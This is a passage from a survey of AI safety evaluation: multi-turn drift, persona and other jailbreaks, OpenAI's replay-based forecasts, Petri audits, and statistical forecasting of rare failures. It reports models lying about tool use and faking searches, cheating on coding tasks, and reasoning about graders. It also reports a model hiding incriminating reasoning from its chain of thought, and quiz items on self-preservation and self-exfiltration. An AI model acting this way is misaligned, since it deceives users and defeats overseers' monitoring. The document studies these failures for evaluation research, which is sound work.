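The paper counts the user's messages as well, so it calls the sixth reply depth 11. Its chart of safe replies falling to roughly 45% by that point shows a single run of one model on the medical request. The averages for all six combinations lie between 38% and 61%. These are rates per reply, but someone who persists needs only one unsafe reply. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply must be at least as high as the highest unsafe rate at any single reply.

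The study used two requests and an automated judge, so it can't show how common the decline is. Salmani and Lewis also stress that they haven't shown that length alone causes it, since repetition, the user's messages and the model's replies all accumulate together. They found that the simulated user's messages became milder over the conversation while the model's replies kept getting less safe, which they take as a sign that earlier concessions make later ones more likely. In Lu and colleagues' data, the latest message mattered most. The two results may reflect different processes, since an innocent conversation that changes topic contains few earlier concessions, while a persistent attacker stays on the same topic.

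### Whether a jailbreak is evidence about ordinary drift

If innocent and hostile inputs move the same internal variable, and that variable affects how likely a harmful answer is, then an attack tells us something about ordinary use. Let $z(x)$ be the model's position on the Assistant Axis after conversation $x$, and suppose that the chance of a harmful answer is some function $f$ of that position. The average rate in use would then be

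$$\bar{p} \approx \sum_x D(x)\, f(z(x))$$

Attacks could help us estimate $f$ at positions that ordinary conversations seldom reach, and we could use records of ordinary conversations to estimate how often they reach those positions. If one conversation in 500 drifted to positions where attacks had shown a 20% chance of harm, we would expect harm in about one conversation in 2,500.

Part of this is well supported for persona-based jailbreaks on the models Lu and colleagues studied. Emotional conversations and criminal roles both moved the models away from the assistant end, and holding the models near it reduced harm in both cases. A successful persona jailbreak is therefore some evidence that later training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character, a weakness that an unhappy user can also expose.

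The same results show why $f$ can't depend on position alone. The angel and the demon were equally far from the assistant but behaved differently, and a conversation about loneliness may move the model towards a devoted companion while a jailbreak moves it towards a criminal. The harms also differ, because the jailbreaks asked for information the model should have withheld, whereas the distressed users mostly needed it to disagree with them. A model could be good at withholding information and bad at disagreeing, or the reverse.

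OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable answers to 93% to 97% of prompts with known jailbreaks, depending on the category. It gave acceptable answers in only 27% of test conversations in which users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had built the mental health test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low score. Still, the model had a serious weakness that its jailbreak scores didn't reveal. By October the updated model scored 93% on the mental health test, while its jailbreak scores rose by only one to three points.

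OpenAI has also acted as if resisting attacks and responding safely to distressed users go together. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send some conversations with distressed users to its reasoning models, partly because these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. It is a reasonable bet that the two abilities share a cause, but the announcement doesn't show that resistance to attack is what helps distressed users.

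A remedy that works for both failures doesn't prove that they share a cause either. Capping might work by making the model answer like an assistant whatever had gone wrong. A more direct test would take innocent and hostile conversations that had brought a model to the same position, ask the same harmful question in each, and compare how often the model gives a harmful answer. Similar rates would support using attacks to estimate the risk from ordinary drift, and very different rates would mean that how the model got there matters as much as the position.

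### Jailbreaks that work in other ways

Many jailbreaks assign no character, and the evidence from the Assistant Axis doesn't extend to them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a feature, a recurring pattern in a model's activations, that responded strongly to jailbreaks built on a persona. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated it more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The other kinds include requests that pose as historical research or fiction, and their success is much weaker evidence of whether an emotional conversation will pull the model out of character.

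*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B activated more features than unsuccessful ones, and that some of the extra features may have been spurious. Training the model to make its activations on successful jailbreaks more like those on unsuccessful ones cut its compliance rate from 46% to 7%. These results look more like confusion about an unfamiliar input than a change of character, although the two could occur together.

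Translating a request into a rare language can also work as an attack without changing the model's character, if the model's signal of harm is weaker in that language. A successful attack in Zulu is good evidence of how the model responds to ordinary Zulu speakers, but poor evidence of how it behaves in a long English conversation.

Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to classify. Hundreds of examples of a compliant assistant might move a model along the Assistant Axis, or might only teach it a pattern of answering without changing its position. The power law is consistent with both possibilities. Recording the model's position as the number of examples grows would help distinguish them.

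## Real traffic, hard prompts and staged audits: which predicts behaviour in use

Tests of drift and jailbreaks seldom come with a measure of how often the behaviour occurs once people are using the model, which would show how much the results matter. A developer can measure this rate after release and check which of its earlier tests came closest to it. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They compared forecasts based on ordinary conversations with forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models fail.

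### Replaying real conversations

The Deployment Simulation method begins with conversations that people had with the model already in service. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything that came after them. The new model then writes the next reply. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for 20 kinds of fault, such as harassment, help with violent crime and lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers use the same grader on a sample of its real replies and compare the rate of each fault with the forecast.

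Let $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the chance that the new model's reply to conversation $x$ has a certain fault. The forecast $\hat r$ and the rate in use $r$ are

$$\hat r = \sum_x D_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x), \qquad r = \sum_x D_{\text{new}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the mix of conversations people had with the previous model and $D_{\text{new}}$ the mix they go on to have with the new one. The forecast should be good if the two mixes are similar and if the model replies in the test as it would in service. The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

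The rival forecast uses Challenging Prompts, the set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses this set in its release decisions. In the same notation, it measures

$$h = \sum_x H(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

where $H$ gives weight only to those prompts. As a result, $h$ is far higher than the rate in use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence, but only about 14 in 100,000 of its replies in use had that fault.

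To turn $h$ into a forecast, Williams and colleagues took the three earlier models and fitted a line for each kind of fault:

$$\log r = \alpha \log h + \beta$$

They then put GPT-5.4's $h$ into the equation. Three points are very few for estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a weak result for this baseline may be partly due to the fit rather than the prompts. They also included a simple forecast that each fault will be as common with the new model as with the last one.

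### Predicting whether a fault becomes more common

The hard prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over the three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). In the other 14, where rates moved less, the two methods did about equally well, with 8 and 9 correct predictions.

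Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any hard prompt in that category, so the set showed no difference between them, although the rate in use rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, so the simulation's advantage is real but small. The extremism rates also rest on few cases, since at 2 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains about four.

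The 92% also counts only rates that moved by a factor of 1.5, and a developer can't know before a release which rates those will be. The score over all 27 changes, 20 correct for the simulation and 16 for the hard prompts, is closer to what a developer can expect. In a forum announcement of the paper, Williams and colleagues describe the 92% as a result of the GPT-5.4 study, but GPT-5.4 accounted for only four of the 13 large changes. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two.

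### Predicting the rate

The GPT-5.4 predictions came closest to a real forecast, because the researchers registered them, along with the statistical tests, before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results as faults per 100,000 replies. The hard prompts don't cover the last three kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | Rate in use | Deployment Simulation | Hard prompts | Forecast of no change |
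|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
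| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

Deployment Simulation gave a better estimate than the hard prompts for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and considered all 512 ways of assigning signs to the nine differences. In 24 of them, the average favoured Deployment Simulation at least as much as in the real data, which gives p = 24/512 = 0.0469.

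The evidence that simulation forecasts behaviour better than hard prompts do is weak, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts they filed before the model's release didn't beat the hard prompts convincingly (p = 0.135). After the release, but before seeing the outcomes, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts, which did much better (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in the hard-prompt baseline, which made the baseline stronger. They reported all three stages.

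Deployment Simulation did not beat the forecast of no change (p = 0.6567). It was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The score is the negative log-likelihood per reply,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the forecast, $N$ the number of replies in the sample and $K$ the number with the fault. It is low when the forecast makes the observed count unsurprising. Because it works per reply, errors on common faults cost far more than errors on rare ones. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and its forecast for extremism 3.5 times too low, yet the first error costs about 40 times as much.

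A few common faults largely determine the average. Excluding fabricated facts would have put Deployment Simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise, would have put it much further behind. This is a reason to examine each fault separately, though the registered hypothesis remains unsupported.

The forecast of no change is hard to beat partly because many rates changed little from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Deployment Simulation was closer than that forecast on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine whose rates changed less. Developers mostly need warning of changes, which a forecast of no change can never give, but the simulation can also predict changes that don't happen.

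The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes, both on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of fault and release. Much of that correlation probably arises because some faults are always hundreds of times more common than others, which a forecast of no change would capture too. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI gives the median as a factor of 1.5.

### Calculator hacking

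Deployment Simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

Such an error can come from the conversations or from the replay. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate in the later replay. Then

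$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations between the two releases. The second measures the difference between the replay and real service, since the model and the conversations are the same in both. The second factor was the main source of the largest errors, including this one. If the replay had reproduced real service perfectly, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5.

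Calculator hacking depends on a tool, and the input $x$ includes tool results that a user never sees. The researchers suspect that the replay didn't bring out the behaviour because it generated replies with different software from the software that serves users, which they have since changed. The model already had the tendency to misuse the browser, but the replay didn't reproduce the conditions that trigger it.

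Finding the same fault is also the method's best success. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had thought to test for it. The researchers later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, and an automated auditor found the fault in the replies. Hard prompts built from earlier models' failures would have caught it only by chance. But this is one discovery, made in retrospect, and the fault was fairly common.

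The mix of conversations still affects how often faults appear. The rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week during one model's service than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions may explain part of that. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but now think it would have been better to use only the latest weeks.

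### What the replay leaves out

The sample covers conversations with ChatGPT's Thinking models by people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, employees, the Codex coding agent and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Someone planning to misuse a model might well prefer a temporary chat or the API, so the rates for help with crime may not hold for those channels.

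Real conversations include jailbreaks, but people wrote those jailbreaks for the previous model. Attackers adapt to the new model after its release, and replaying earlier conversations can't capture those new attempts. A forecast that the model will rarely help with violent crime is therefore mostly evidence about how it responds to ordinary users and old attacks.

The new model also writes only one reply in the replay, and everything before that reply comes from a conversation with the older model, including the older model's refusals and concessions. If the new model tends to give way a little at the tenth message and a little more at the twentieth, the simulation will never test it in the conversation that results. In preliminary experiments, replaying several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But those estimates are averages over all traffic, so they could stay accurate even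 if the simulation misjudges a small number of very long conversations.

Very rare faults escape the method altogether. For GPT-5.4, the researchers asked how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the auditor always finds a fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. The smallest detectable rate $\theta$ then satisfies

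$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

This gives a floor of about 0.00286%, or 1 reply in 35,000. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and rarely fewer than ten. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but a service that answers ten million messages a day could still have a new fault just below this floor that occurs about 280 times daily. The limit of 1 in 200,000 that OpenAI gives elsewhere is for measuring faults it already tracks, which takes fewer cases than discovering a new one. Estimating the rate of anything rarer means extrapolating beyond the sample.

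OpenAI graded its own models with its own grader, and used the same one for both the forecast and the check. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception before release, it will miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. The registered predictions, the published corrections and the reported failure to beat the forecast of no change make the comparison between methods more trustworthy, but they can't reveal what the grader fails to detect.

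For several faults, the grader relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For example, OpenAI counts an invented fact only if the chain of thought indicates that the model believed it was false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. A forecast that relies on this text could therefore show falling fault rates partly because the model reveals less in it.

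### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It matters here because a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested would make tests look reassuring. Williams and colleagues measured signs of this awareness in replies that GPT-5.2 produced in real use, in a replay of its own conversations and in a range of conventional tests.

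Separate copies of GPT-5.2, given the transcripts and asked which came from tests, labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests. They gave the same label to 5.4% of the real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the replayed ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the wrongly labelled real conversations seem to have come from people trying out the model or getting help with school assignments.

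The model also sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that somebody was testing its alignment. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. Metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. In the replay, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

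That closeness isn't surprising, since the replayed messages are real. The remaining risk is that something in the setup reveals the test to the model. According to a comment under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and other unexpected events lead models to mention testing in both real and simulated use, and GPT models may mention it less in simulation for that reason.

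Agents are harder to replay convincingly because their results depend on files, websites and other software that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the 50% expected from guessing.

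### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI now regularly includes these forecasts in its release documents. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It forecast that sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes were statistically significant, at a threshold of 0.1 and without a correction for testing several categories. With about ten categories, one such result could easily be due to chance.

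The card gives a median error of 1.2 for the simulation, but this figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. It measures how well the replay reproduces real service and leaves out how conversations change between releases. OpenAI also says it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. So as of July, GPT-5.4 still had the fullest comparison between forecast and outcome.

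For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also reports scores on hard prompts, with a warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Astra did better than its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but the card notes that earlier GPT models were expected to score low because attacking models had produced the prompts to break them.

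### Public conversations in place of private ones

Few outsiders can check any of this, since only OpenAI has its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their transcripts published. Sheahan and Carroll, both at OpenAI, had five of the company's models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of fault and compared the rates with those in real use.

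The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, and about two thirds contained no more than two user messages. In 3%, the user only said hello. Even so, the forecasts were informative. For 95% of them, the rate in use was within a factor of 11 of the forecast, across faults ranging from very rare to common. Williams and colleagues report that the average error for three GPT-5 models was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat predicted which of two models would do better more accurately than guessing, but they were wrong 36.1% of the time.

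Forecasts from WildChat were worst for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger on these faults than on the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight faults in the misalignment group, which includes these six. The larger number must come from a different kind of average, perhaps one in which a few near-zero forecasts produce enormous ratios. Forecasts for the agentic faults were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance variation in small counts, so the difference is real, but 37 shouldn't be read as a typical error.

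The faults that WildChat predicts badly are those that depend on something its old conversations lack. People chatting with GPT-3.5 in 2023 had no long-running agent to ask about its progress, so few conversations lead up to a false report. Calculator hacking, one of the six, is an exception. GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat as in real use, probably because even an old arithmetic question can lead the model to use a calculator.

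### How Petri searches

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with a test that uses no real conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for staging audits of language models. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes, in ordinary language, a situation to set up and a behaviour to look for. In one example, an assistant at a wealth management firm finds a file showing that its instructions will be replaced the next day.

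A language model called the auditor then simulates everything around the model under test. It writes the standing instructions and the user's messages, invents the tools and makes up their outputs. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them on 36 qualities, including deception of the user, self-preservation and cooperation with harmful requests.

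Petri's search is adversarial but modest, since one auditor typically makes a single attempt at each seed, with some backtracking. The published scores are averages over all the seeds, not the worst result. Anthropic says the scores are useful for comparing models but rarely in absolute terms, because many seeds don't try to elicit the behaviour a given score measures. It also says it did not build Petri primarily as a benchmark.

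The auditor's behaviour can reveal that the model is being tested. Anthropic found that the auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people's messages do, and asked almost six times as many questions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves. Together with edits to the old seeds, these additions cut the rate at which Claude models showed evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, which suggests that awareness hadn't been hiding much bad behaviour. The score for drastic action that a model takes on its own did fall. Anthropic thinks some models missed the opportunities for such action once the auditor had made them less obvious.

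In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. The third version of the auditing tool Petri has an add-on that runs audits inside the software that surrounds the model in real use.

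### Why two very different tests agree

Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults, and ranked the models by the share of replies it flagged. They then compared this ranking with one based on Petri, taken from a chart in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls automated audits of this kind the best measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one.

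Eleven models appeared in both rankings, one from an audit full of invented emergencies and the other from a sample of old chats, some of them only greetings. The rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Their Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two orders match exactly, was 0.973.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. WildChat may measure a broad safety quality that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high, which is what Petri's designers want to measure. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, following instructions carelessly, agreeing to too much or refusing the wrong things. In that case, both tests measure the models' general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

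The models' ages could account for much of the agreement under either explanation. Anthropic reports that recent models do better than their predecessors on most of Petri's scores, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend over time with WildChat. Any two measures that improve with each generation will rank models in a similar order, even if they measure unrelated things. A fairer comparison would use models released within a few months of each other, but there are few such groups among the 11 models.

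The comparison has its own weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in Leike's chart from release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. The order of the 15 models hardly changed when they replaced the judge with o3, an older model, but o3 is also OpenAI's. Anthropic found signs of this bias in GPT-5 when using it as a judge for Petri. However, a bias towards one company's models would normally make the two rankings differ more, so it doesn't explain the match.

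Petri's separate scores offer one way to tell the explanations apart. Researchers could rank the models only by scores for serious behaviour, such as undermining oversight, and compare that ranking with the one from WildChat. The two should still match if the WildChat ranking reflects a deep safety quality, but match less closely if the original agreement came from ordinary faults. A weak match would be hard to interpret, however, if serious misbehaviour has become so rare in the newest models that their scores barely differ.

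An experiment would be more convincing than another correlation. Researchers could train one copy of a model to invent fewer facts and follow instructions better, without changing its behaviour in high-stakes situations. If its overall Petri score improved a great deal, the score would mostly measure ordinary quality. They could train another copy to undermine oversight when it has the chance, without changing its everyday behaviour. Replaying old chats would probably miss the change, since hardly any of them offer that chance.

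Leike's account suggests that serious faults don't simply rise and fall with a model's general quality. Anthropic made training data aimed specifically at agentic misalignment, where an agent acts against the people it works for, and he reports that the rate of this behaviour in the company's tests has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a targeted fix can remove one serious fault, a model's good record on ordinary conversations wouldn't show that its developer had made the fix.

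## Predicting rare failures from a small test

Replays of past conversations can't measure the rarest faults, so testers have to extrapolate. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published a way to do this from the probability that each of 100 to 1,000 test inputs elicits the fault.

The method needs a supply of inputs of one kind, which can come from ordinary users or from a program that writes attacks, so it can measure both kinds of evidence on the same scale. If a tester tries $n$ inputs, the value of $p(x)$ for the worst one is roughly the value that a deployment would meet once in every $n$ inputs of that kind.

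### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues consider $n$ inputs, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, that a model will receive in use. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, $\max_i p(x_i)$. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%, so it counts only inputs that produce the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each input once:

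$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The table shows how the measures differ for the three imaginary models from the start, each of which can receive a million different inputs. The values are for 100,000 random inputs and a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten inputs fail 90% of the time | 90%, if a bad input turns up (63% chance) | 1 in 100,000 | 59% |
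| B: 100,000 inputs fail 90% of the time | 90% | 1 in 10 | almost 100% |
| C: every input fails 9 times in a million | 9 in a million | 0 | 59% |

Jones and colleagues found the pattern of model C in real models, where many small chances added up to a high aggregate risk.

### The straight line in the tail

To forecast any of these measures, a tester needs to know how high $p(x)$ climbs among inputs too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues give each input a score:

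$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$, and it spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of inputs that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line:

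$$\log \Pr[\text{score} > \psi] = -k\psi + c$$

The tester fits $k$ and $c$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one input in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-1/k}, \quad A = e^{-c/k}$$

Every tenfold rise in the number of inputs therefore multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor.

Suppose the top 1% of inputs in a test reach $p = 0.1\%$ and the top 0.1% reach 1%. Then $-\log p$ shrinks by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61 (using natural logarithms). The forecast is that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

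| Share of inputs | $-\log p$ | $p$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

Someone who assumed that $p$ would keep rising tenfold would have forecast 10% and then 100%, so the choice of curve matters. The argument for this curve is partly an analogy. Jones and colleagues point out that a model's pretraining error falls by a similar law as developers use more computation, and that picking the worst of many inputs is also a kind of optimisation.

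Small measurement errors also change the forecasts. If the top 0.1% had reached 0.5% instead of 1%, the two forecasts would be 1.7% and 4.4%. A tester who samples 100 answers to an input with a true $p$ of 1% has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

### How good the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 indirect requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk over 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions from before safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as treating $-\log p$ as log-normal.

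The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. A forecast that is too low can make an unsafe release look safe.

The average forecast error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 2,000 on average (geometric mean). The forecast and actual probabilities were very small, because the experiment mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the forbidden information. The average absolute error was always below 0.02.

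The method's advantage was greater for behaviour frequency. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, and the baseline's by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

A smaller experiment, closer to real misuse, sampled 100 or more answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked each answer for a key piece of information. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest value from the test. When the worst-query risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

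Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine, and under each one asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two options, one of them misaligned. Of these questions, 41 were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

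On single questions, forecasts of the highest chance were off by an average of 0.05 across all three kinds of behaviour, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the chance above 50%, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. An error of 0.14 is large when the aim is to predict whether a model will cross 50%. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions. The researchers also caution that the option a model chooses in a quiz may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

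### Inputs from somewhere else

The forecasts assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. If deployment differs only in the number of inputs, extending the line on the chart is enough, but a different mix of inputs would need its own line.

An adaptive attacker bases each attempt on how the previous ones went, so $n$ in the formula no longer counts independent draws. The inputs also come from a mix that the tester never sampled. A forecast based on random draws would greatly underestimate the risk, since a guided search can need far fewer tries to find a failure. New users and new uses can change the mix too, but there is no reason to expect them to shift it towards failures in particular.

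Even if the mix of inputs stays the same, the method works only when elicitation probabilities rise gradually towards the worst inputs. A small test can't predict failures from an isolated weak spot like the one in the concrete block. For example, a test of 1,000 inputs on model A will almost certainly miss all ten bad inputs. Every observed $p$ will then be zero, leaving no tail to extrapolate from.

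### Small chances and ordinary rewordings

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, since a model can express the same information in many ways. Sampling thousands of answers to every input is expensive, however. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample answers from this unsafe version $U$, and correct for the change:

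$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{M(o_j \mid x)}{U(o_j \mid x)}\,B(o_j)$$

Here $M(o \mid x)$ and $U(o \mid x)$ are the chances that the original and unsafe models give answer $o$. A harmful answer that the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

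They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once with its most likely words, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of those may be mistakes by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. Olmo's lower total suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but even rare errors can greatly inflate a count of requests with at least one flag in 10,000 answers.

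Angell and colleagues' results on rewording matter more for ordinary use. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama's chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Choosing the worst of 25 is a small adversarial search, but 25 people asking the same question in their own words would produce a similar range of wordings. The measured chance for any one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the question.

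Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts, and the forecast set was only about twice the size of the sample.

### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Failures can also be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare, even when the model's answers involve no chance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that always choose the most likely next token, so that $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1. They estimate how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token, which is the average $\bar p$ in the notation used earlier.

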